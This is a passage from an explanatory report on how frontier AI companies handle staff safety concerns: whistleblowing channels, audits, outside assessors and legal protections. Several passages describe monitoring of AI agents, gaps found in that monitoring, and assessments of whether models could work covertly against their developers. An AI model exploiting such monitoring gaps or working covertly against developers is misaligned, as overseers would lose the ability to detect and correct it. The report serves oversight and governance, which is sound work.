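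| Board committee | Can overrule the chief executive | Meets a few times a year and depends on executives for information |
| Outside service | Can hide the reporter's identity from the company | Works for a fee from the company and can only pass reports on |

The strongest objections concern lawyers. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to be wary of channels run by a legal department, because company lawyers must act in the company's interest. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns, repeats this advice. Finding problems early is often in the company's interest too, but Nadia cannot tell in advance whether the lawyer will see her report as an early warning or as a future lawsuit.

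A sensible arrangement is for a compliance officer to receive reports and for a named director to get a copy of each one automatically. Otherwise the compliance officer alone decides what the board hears. Reports about senior executives should go straight to the director. In Nadia's company, Grace is the compliance officer and Henrik is the named director.

### Why anonymity fails in a team of eight

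Nadia sends her report without her name. The software also hides her computer's address, so Grace really cannot look her up.

Nadia's manager can still work out that she wrote the report. To be useful, it has to mention the 14 conversations, which only her team of eight has seen. One of the eight is the manager, two joined after the retraining and one was on leave. Of the remaining four, only Nadia objected in the meeting.

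Anonymity protects a reporter much better when hundreds of people could have seen the same thing. Even then, it makes the investigation harder, unless the system lets Grace send questions and the reporter reply without giving a name. It also prevents the company from checking later whether the reporter came to any harm. But some people will report only anonymously, so a company that refuses anonymous reports will lose warnings.

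Grace could also protect Nadia by requesting the test records of three teams as part of a routine audit, so that her questions do not reveal that anyone complained. She should tell Nadia that colleagues may guess who raised the concern, and ask her before doing anything that would make this more likely. If the danger is serious, Grace may have to go ahead without Nadia's agreement. The company should also forbid attempts to identify anyone who reports a concern anonymously. British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays for such an attempt in 2018.

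### From the report to an answer

Grace has to triage the report, which means deciding how urgent it is and who should look at it. She would recognise a forged invoice, but she may not know why repeating a test on conversations used in training proves little. She needs an engineer from another product who can explain this within a day. Inside experts know the systems but may be friends with the people involved. Outside experts are more independent but can take weeks to get access, and Nadia's launch is in two weeks.

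The engineer agrees with Nadia that the clean result is weak evidence. Grace should now be able to ask Leila to hold the launch until somebody has checked. Otherwise, customers may have the model before the investigation finishes.

Nobody from Nadia's team should run the investigation, nor should anyone who reports to the executive who wants the launch. The investigators will need the team's help to find the records, but they should write the conclusions themselves. In this case, they write 200 new test conversations on the same subjects, and the model fails nine of them. They can therefore answer the safety question without deciding whether Nadia's manager was careless, dishonest or just in a hurry.

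Like Yusuf, Grace needs deadlines. She might have two working days to acknowledge a report, three more to decide who will examine it, and a month between updates. A deadline for finishing the investigation would be riskier because it encourages shallow work. When a launch is close, she should set the deadlines by working back from the launch date.

Grace should then tell Nadia what the investigators found and what the company changed. Privacy may prevent Grace from disclosing whether anyone was disciplined, but she can still say that the model failed nine new tests and that the launch has moved by three weeks.

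### Appeals and later checks

Suppose instead that the investigators had dismissed Nadia's report after reading only her manager's summary. She should be able to appeal to a committee of the board. Directors can ask whether qualified people looked at the right evidence, and send the case back if not, even though they cannot rerun the tests themselves.

Appeals take up directors' time, and a few people will appeal every decision, so the company can allow only one appeal per case and only where the possible harm is serious. Without any appeal, a developer who still thinks people are in danger has little choice but to give up or go outside the company.

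Retaliation may come long after the case closes, and it is often hard to see. AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes an AI employee who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Nadia's manager might give her duller work or stop inviting her to planning meetings. Someone outside her department should compare her pay, ratings and projects with her teammates' after three, six and twelve months. The twelve-month check matters most because it is likely to include her annual review and bonus.

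A manager who gives a developer a poor rating after the developer reports a concern should be able to point to problems that somebody recorded before the report. The rating alone does not prove retaliation, since someone can raise a good concern and also do bad work.

### The policies of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that discouraged former staff from criticising it. The version OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January is much longer. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed Anthropic's March 2026 version on 29 points. The Anthropic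 column below relies on these two accounts.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What people may report | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of its policy on catastrophic risks; other policies cover other misconduct |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for OpenAI; in the EU, also former staff and others | Employees, board members and, apparently, research partners |
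| Who receives reports | For safety concerns, the compliance team | The Responsible Scaling Officer; the company's president if the report is about that officer |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, with two-way messages through an outside provider |
| Investigation | Misconduct gets an investigation; safety concerns get a review with experts | Full marks from the institute for expertise and independence |
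| Deadlines | For misconduct, two working days to acknowledge and normally 30 days to update; none for safety concerns | None that earned a mark |
| Appeal | None | None |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible 30 to 45 days after some misconduct cases close | None that earned a mark |
| Reports to authorities | Always allowed, without telling OpenAI | Full marks for explaining this right |
| Review of the channel itself | No commitment | A promise of monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

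OpenAI's channel has a broader scope, and Nadia could use it, but it offers her less than it seems to. OpenAI sets deadlines for handling reports of misconduct but not for safety concerns. It promises to say when a safety review has ended, but states that the review is not a formal investigation. The review aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The compliance team may conclude that they are, and leave the decision unchanged.

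OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this. Experts disagree in good faith about AI safety, and a compliance officer should not settle a scientific dispute by finding someone guilty. Still, a safety concern can be more urgent than a false expense claim, so it is odd that only the expense claim has a deadline for a reply. OpenAI could promise to reply to safety concerns within two days without treating them as accusations.

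The weakness of Anthropic's channel is that reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who knows the safety policy better than almost anyone but also helps decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A developer who thinks a release broke the policy may therefore be reporting it to someone who approved the release. In that case, the report can go to the president, Daniela Amodei, whose brother is the chief executive and shares in those decisions. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate route for reports about senior executives. Letting developers report directly to the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a simple improvement.

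AIWI reviewed OpenAI's earlier three-page policy and judged that the new policy fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It still found no way to appeal, no clear independence from executives, and no sign that staff could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a policy may not change that.

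The last point became more pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers denied going beyond their jobs, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI had lost trust in him for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Koch leads AIWI and is not a neutral observer. Nobody outside has seen all the evidence.

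OpenAI's policy forbids both retaliation and unauthorised disclosure, so it is consistent with either account. The dispute, as Koch describes it, was not about a report to the internal channel, but developers will probably think of it when deciding whether to use that channel. When a company dismisses someone who has raised safety concerns, the board should have an outsider review the evidence before the dismissal takes effect.

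### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a full policy by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence.

Google's public code of conduct lists where staff can take concerns and forbids retaliation, but the detailed policy is internal. Google described more of that policy in the institute's survey and scored 5.6 out of 10 for quality, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4, but outsiders cannot check most of the information behind Google's score.

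Meta publishes a harassment policy and runs a reporting line. Its code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that is not public. Meta told the institute that it was preparing a procedure for AI risks, under which staff could report anonymously and all reports would go to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Meta scored 4.7, but the institute thought Meta's efforts to silence critics undermined this.

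xAI scored 1.0. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it answered that it had a policy but kept it private. The safety framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of an incident, without explaining how an employee would do this.

Companies have little to lose by publishing their whistleblowing policies, because the policies contain no trade secrets. Some still object to being asked. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

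### Grading a channel from outside

AIWI asks companies to meet two levels of transparency. At Level 1, a company publishes its whole reporting policy, including who may report, who investigates, how long investigations take and what protection people get. AIWI assigns Level 0 to companies that only state that a policy exists. At Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how the channel works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were.

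OpenAI has reached Level 1, and so has Anthropic for the published part of its policy. No frontier developer has reached Level 2, although what it requires is not unusual. AIWI cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has occasionally released information about use of its channel, and since it has promised monitoring, it could probably publish more.

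Both levels measure openness, not quality. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that show it treats reporters badly.

The Future of Life Institute tries to measure quality, but small differences in its scores mean little. It gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous messages, which OpenAI's policy clearly offers. Correcting this would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for two deadlines that do not apply to safety concerns, and removing those marks would lower the average by 0.8. No company scored anything for checking on reporters for a year after a case or for measuring how well its channel works, and this finding is more reliable than the small differences between averages.

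*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria, including a strong speak-up culture. This was one of the criteria for risk culture, along with the tone that leaders set and staff's everyday attention to risk, and it counted towards the governance score. The median company scored 20% on governance. A company that combined the best governance commitments of all twelve would have scored 75%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting their rivals' commitments.

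These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not how they behave. A company that keeps its policy on raising concerns in a separate document could score badly on speaking up and still have a good channel.

### Rules that make managers responsible for voice

British financial regulators require banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms to make one person, the whistleblowers' champion, responsible for overseeing the channel. The champion is normally a non-executive director and does not have to handle cases. The champion oversees the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the firm's arrangements, including protection from retaliation, and makes sure the board gets a report on them at least once a year.

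Henrik does much the same job voluntarily. The advantage is that the board knows whom to ask if the channel fails. But a part-time director may see only what the compliance department chooses to show, and other managers may come to think that listening to staff is the champion's job.

The Financial Conduct Authority partly addressed this in guidance that took effect on 1 September 2026. A manager at a financial firm who makes no reasonable effort to let staff speak up safely can now breach the regulator's conduct rules. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, this applies to project leaders and others with informal authority as well as to senior managers. Managers are responsible only for problems that they knew or should have known about and had the authority to act on.

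The guidance covers only non-financial misconduct, such as bullying and harassment. If Nadia worked at a bank and her colleagues bullied her after her report, a manager who ignored the bullying could be in breach. A manager who was polite to her but ignored what she said about the tests would not breach this guidance, though a senior manager's general duty to take reasonable steps might still apply. The regulator has in effect described a duty to make speaking up safe, but that duty does not cover warnings like Nadia's, which matter most when a system is opaque.

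Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's examples of this include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower protection policy and making the policy easy to find, for instance by publishing it on the company's website. They also include internal channels that people use and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. But these are only examples, and Google, which signed the Code in 2025, still had not published its policy by June 2026.

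### Do more internal reports mean less trouble?

The best-known evidence is a 2020 study by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, who examined nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed American firms. The data came from NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, including Anthropic.

Stubben and Welch found that firms whose staff made more reports through these systems had fewer material lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements over the next three years. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, roughly the gap between an average firm and one with clearly more reports, was associated with about 7% fewer lawsuits and about 20% less paid to settle them.

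Firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that many firms with few reports had problems they failed to hear about. If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, we would expect reports and lawsuits to rise together.

The study does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Good management could explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits, since a well-run firm might encourage staff to speak up and also treat its customers better. The researchers adjusted for differences between firms, but nobody can fully measure good management. All the firms had also chosen to buy the same company's product. Showing causation would require introducing channels at randomly chosen firms and comparing them with the rest.

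The results may also not apply to AI. Most reports to internal reporting systems are about problems like harassment, theft or false accounts, which investigators know how to check. Nobody has done a similar study of warnings about AI models.

### Twelve reports from 4,000 people

NAVEX also compiles the usual benchmark for how many reports a company should expect. In its 2024 data, the median company received 1.57 reports per 100 employees.

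Suppose Leila's company has 4,000 staff and uses a rounded benchmark of 1.5 reports per 100 staff a year. It should expect 4,000 ÷ 100 × 1.5 = 60 reports a year, but it receives 12.

Chance is unlikely to explain why the company received only 12 reports, because if 60 were its normal number, most years would bring between 45 and 75. But Henrik still cannot tell whether the company has few problems or many silent employees. Perhaps staff settle most problems with their managers, or report them to Yusuf, whose log does not count towards the 12. Perhaps they have never heard of the channel, or were put off by what happened to the last person who used it. Even 60 reports would not settle whether employees are keeping quiet about problems with models, because all 60 could be about expenses and rude colleagues.

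Henrik needs measures that would come out differently in a safe company and a silent one. The figures here are invented, and both companies receive 12 reports:

| Measure | Company with few problems | Company with silent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who saw a serious problem and told someone able to act (anonymous survey) | 90% | 20% |
| Reports upheld | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Typical time to a full answer | 3 weeks | 5 months |
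| Named reporters who left within a year | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Test report | A specialist reads it within two days | Nobody opens it for three weeks |

The survey is the most direct measure, because it reaches people who never used the channel. It should also cover whether they know the channel exists. AIWI's interviews suggest that many people at frontier developers do not know about their company's channel or do not understand it, and one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on the channel. Henrik should make sure that nobody can find out who has read the policy.

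The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Leila's company could meet that threshold even if up to 1,200 people did not agree, so Henrik should look at where in the company they work.

A high share of upheld reports, such as 11 of 12, may mean that people speak up only when they are certain, in which case a developer with an odd result and no explanation would stay silent. A very low share could mean that investigators dismiss reports too readily. NAVEX's customers typically uphold a little under half of reports.

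Henrik also needs to be careful when interpreting what happens to people after they report a concern. Two of the 12 reports were anonymous, so he can follow only the other ten reporters. If a tenth of all staff leave each year, he would expect about one of those ten to leave within a year. Four or more would leave by chance only about 1% of the time. That many departures would be a good reason to investigate but not proof of retaliation, because unhappy people may be more likely both to report and to leave.

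### Sending a test report

Henrik can test the channel by asking a trusted engineer to submit an invented concern, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks on them.

The test report should resemble the warnings that are easiest to lose. For example, the engineer could describe six strange transcripts, admit having no explanation for them, and ask for anonymity. The report should not accuse a real person. The people who run the channel should know that tests happen every year, but not when. Henrik should stop the test before anyone interviews staff or delays a launch because of it.

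He then records how long each step took and whether the report reached someone who understood it. He also checks whether anyone tried to identify the sender and whether his own copy arrived. Suppose the compliance team acknowledges the report within a day but closes it a week later because the reporter "did not identify a cause". Henrik has then found the fault that would have stopped Nadia, and he can correct it by changing a rule and training two people.

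He should repeat the test with a report about a senior executive, because a channel that handles ordinary concerns may fail when the report is about someone powerful. He cannot learn from any test how managers will treat someone who reports a real concern, because the engineer who filed the test report never risked losing their job.

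## Adding checks that do not depend on anyone speaking up

Even a channel that passes all of Henrik's tests works only if somebody uses it, so he also needs a way to catch problems that several developers have seen but none has reported.

### Five developers and one shared fear

In a hypothetical example, five developers notice the same problem in a model, and each has a 30% chance of speaking up. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the company hears about the problem about 83% of the time.

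Now suppose all five work for a manager who ended a colleague's project after the last complaint. They would all speak up in weeks when the manager seems approachable and stay silent in other weeks. Each developer still speaks up 30% of the time, but because they all do so in the same weeks, the company now hears about only 30% of problems.

| Chance that the company learns of the problem | Developers decide independently | One fear governs all five |
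|---|---|---|
| Five developers, no other check | 83% | 30% |
| Ten developers, no other check | 97% | 30% |
| Five developers and an independent check that catches half of all problems | 92% | 65% |

The check halves the number of missed problems in both teams, which means catching about eight more problems in every hundred in the first team and 35 more in the frightened team. If Henrik can run only one audit this year, he should send it to the team whose members all have the same reason to keep quiet. That reason could be a frightening manager, a bonus that depends on the launch date, or a shared belief that nobody should report a result they cannot explain.

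The 65% holds only if the check is independent of the developers. An auditor who reads only the team's summaries will miss whatever the team left out, and the figure falls back to 30%. In Nadia's case, such an auditor would have seen clean test results. The investigators found the failures because they wrote new tests.

Software that monitors models can also provide a check. It can review far more of a model's activity than any auditor could, but a person still has to act on its warnings.

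### Internal audit and the three lines

Most listed companies divide risk management among three groups, called lines. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for its risks. A risk or compliance team advises them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors then check the work of both groups and report to the board, so that executives cannot change what the directors are told. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that companies training the most capable models should do the same.

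The auditors' job is easy to confuse with the risk team's. Schuett explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer.

Suppose Leila's company appoints Beatriz as head of internal audit, and she can investigate without waiting for a complaint. She picks five of last year's releases at random and traces each claim in the board's papers back to the original test records. She finds out who decided which tests to run, and whether the people who graded the results had also built the model. She sits in on meetings and compares what staff do with what the company's safety framework requires.

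Schuett also suggests that auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, although this is not one of their usual tasks. A developer has more reason to trust them because they are outside management, and can show them confidential material because they still work for the company. But if Beatriz took over the internal channel from Grace, somebody else would have to audit it.

Schuett acknowledges several limits. Audits annoy busy people and can delay a release by weeks or months. Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Very few people know both auditing and AI, so Schuett recommends that companies teach AI to some auditors and auditing to some AI specialists.

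Auditors' lack of skill is probably the most serious limit when the system is opaque. An auditor who does not know why a model should face new test questions may confirm only that somebody ran the tests and signed the report. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance, but none of them examined AI safety.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Schuett found no sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function, and none seems to have announced one for AI safety since. Large listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta do have internal auditors, but they have traditionally worked on accounts and compliance. Anthropic created a team to show by experiment how its alignment methods might fail. This resembles part of an auditor's job, although Schuett does not describe the team as reporting to the board.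 An agreement that six companies signed in September 2026 comes closest to a general adoption of the three lines.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

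1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and sees that somebody fixes any faults.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

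A company that did all this properly would have much of what Schuett recommends. But a board should find out who the internal team reports to. If it reports to the head of research, it belongs to the second line, and the company still has no internal auditors.

The accord is voluntary. It is one page long, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a common testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves.

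On 3 December the companies and the heads of the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines, including one for hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports. According to Reuters, the internal teams are also due by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. So the companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will measure them against.

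The government cannot fine a company for missing a deadline in a nonbinding agreement. The company's promise may still matter in court, because a state can argue that the company misled the public about its safety practices, as California has done in its suit against OpenAI.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes what Anthropic gave METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi quotes the terms at length.

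| Assessor | Access | Choice of questions | Right to publish | Company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR controls its methods and criteria | Yes, without Anthropic's approval | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
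| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four agreed claims about whether models could work covertly against developers | Two reports, which will list the questions Apollo could not assess | Redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model, sample transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run | Yes, after redaction | Redaction of confidential information |
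| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests, safety case documents and approved staff, for six weeks | How good and how complete those tests are | Yes, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | How to monitor and debug training | Yes, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Redaction of confidential information |

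OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. CNA's account of Anthropic's terms mentions redactions but not a right to ask for delays.

A developer who is afraid to speak would care most about the rules on conversations. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

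Under these rules, Apollo can test OpenAI's models without help from a whistleblower, but it offers little to a team that is afraid of its manager, because somebody in Nadia's position would have to tell the company before talking to Apollo. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This is a reasonable protection against rumours, and Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

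The agreements also leave out some of an internal auditor's work. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the company wants its evaluators to check whether it follows its own safety commitments, and that they should speak directly to employees.

### What outside assessors have found

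Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several gaps, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has closed every gap that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The researchers were not allowed to reveal what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, though they expected this restriction to be looser in future.

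METR then spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, in a project separate from the new embedded team's work. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

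In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that its July models had posed little catastrophic risk. But they thought those models had plausibly crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic's staff might have raised the same doubt internally, but the public would probably not have heard about it.

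Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, however, and have to take its word for much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

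A company's own directors should not have this problem, because redactions are meant to keep secrets from rivals, and directors are already bound to protect the company's secrets. Henrik should therefore insist on reading every assessor's report before anybody redacts it, and on meeting the assessors without executives in the room.

### Depending on the company's goodwill

Critics object that an assessor who needs the company's permission for access will be careful not to offend it. The companies choose their assessors, decide what to show them and need not invite them back. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

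The negotiations partly support this objection. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Within three days, Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

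Funding for evaluators is a further problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. An organisation that studies frontier models cannot do much without access, so refusing payment makes it only partly independent of the companies.

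Still, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report three weeks after Anthropic let METR's staff in. Expelling METR after that would have looked terrible, so a well-known assessor has some protection. A newcomer has less, and Anthropic's least trusted evaluators need the company's approval to publish anything. The biosecurity group SecureBio started on those terms.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with an accounting standard, but even a fully independent AI assessor would still have to decide what counts as a passing result.

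A board has good reason to distrust a clean report from an assessor who has narrow access and depends on the company's goodwill, but much less reason to ignore an unfavourable one. It can reduce this dependence by signing fixed-term contracts that executives cannot end early. It should also ask each assessor for a list of the requests the company refused.

### Near-miss reports in aviation

Older industries have also made it safer to speak up. Their methods still depend on someone coming forward, but they can keep fear from silencing a whole team at once.

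In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason to hesitate before admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports.

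A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a report with a name and telephone number. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the pilot with questions. They then remove the identifying details, warn the FAA or others about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database. If the pilot reports within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension for an accidental violation. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

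NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter. This is good evidence that people will use such a system, and its alerts have helped correct confusing charts and procedures. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but nobody can say how many lives the system has saved, because aircraft, training and collision warnings have improved too. The database also cannot show how common a problem is, because pilots choose what to report.

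AI companies could use something similar, because they can face the same hazards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations involving a single testing firm. A shared database might help one company learn from another's near miss before its own models cause harm.

Some features of the aviation scheme would be hard to copy:

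- **Immunity.** Pilots fear losing a licence, and the FAA can promise not to take it. AI developers have no licence and mostly fear their employers, so a regulator's promise would not protect them.
- **Anonymity.** Thousands of crews fly the same aircraft. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a useful description of an incident could identify the company and perhaps the team.
- **Recognition.** A pilot knows what altitude the aircraft should have been at. A developer with eleven strange records may not know whether they count as a near miss.

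As well as collecting reports, many airlines analyse recorder data from ordinary flights, which can reveal a dangerously fast landing whether or not the pilots mention it.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a procedure for employees who think the agency has got a safety decision wrong. It works roughly like this:

1. The employee files a "differing professional opinion", which explains in writing what is wrong with the decision and what could happen as a result.
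2. A senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three people who did not take part in the decision. The employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the dispute, examines the evidence and writes a report.
4. The senior manager decides and gives written reasons. The employee can appeal to a more senior official.

The NRC can then publish the file if the employee agrees. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the agency's chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and Peck lost an appeal in 2014. The plant stayed open, but anyone can now read both sides' arguments.

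Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, had more success but waited much longer. In 1991 he raised the problem of cracked tubes in nuclear plants' steam generators. Ten years later an expert advisory committee agreed with some of his concerns, and the agency began further work.

These cases show that the procedure can produce a reasoned answer and occasionally change the agency's plans, but not that it makes plants safer. No one has compared similar regulators with and without it. Some NRC staff have also said in surveys that they doubt the procedure works or worry that using it would hurt their careers.

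An AI company would have to change several things about the NRC's approach. Ten years, or even a few months, is too long when a launch is two weeks away. An AI executive may also gain a great deal from a launch, unlike the NRC's managers, who do not earn more if a plant stays open. And a developer of an opaque model often cannot give a technical basis for an objection, as an NRC engineer usually can.

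Leila's company could give a three-member panel five working days to report and let the developer choose one member. The panel should accept unexplained objections, as Leila's reporting rules already do. If the launch could cause irreversible harm, the company should hold it until the panel reports. To keep the number of cases manageable, the company could let developers use the procedure only after a manager has refused their request in writing.

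One developer would still have to be brave enough to file, but the company would then have to answer in writing even if the other four said nothing. The manager whose decision the panel reviews should have no say in that developer's next bonus.

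## Reporting outside the company and protection from retaliation

A developer who has failed to persuade a manager, the staff who handle internal reports and a review panel can drop the matter or report it outside the company. Developers who report outside can lose their jobs and, at an AI company, often shares worth a lot of money. Whether the law protects them depends on where they work, what they report and whom they tell.

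### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign contracts with very broad bans on criticism and disclosure. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the contracts would have barred former staff from ever criticising the company, even over facts that were already public. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

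Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused anyway. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the value of the shares he risked at nearly $2 million. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. But the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the law still lets companies ask for such contracts. These contracts can keep people quiet even if no court would enforce them, because departing employees who challenge the terms risk losing their shares if the challenge fails.

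In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not take away anyone's earned shares for such criticism.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
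3. Let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI's retreat met much of the demand about contracts, and the internal channels that some companies have since set up partly meet the demand for anonymous reporting. The demand about confidential information is much more radical because it would let an employee judge that the company's own procedures had failed.

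A senior manager can quickly check for a similar problem by reading the contract that departing developers have to sign. If it does not plainly allow them to report dangers to the authorities, the manager should have it changed.

### Dangers that break no law

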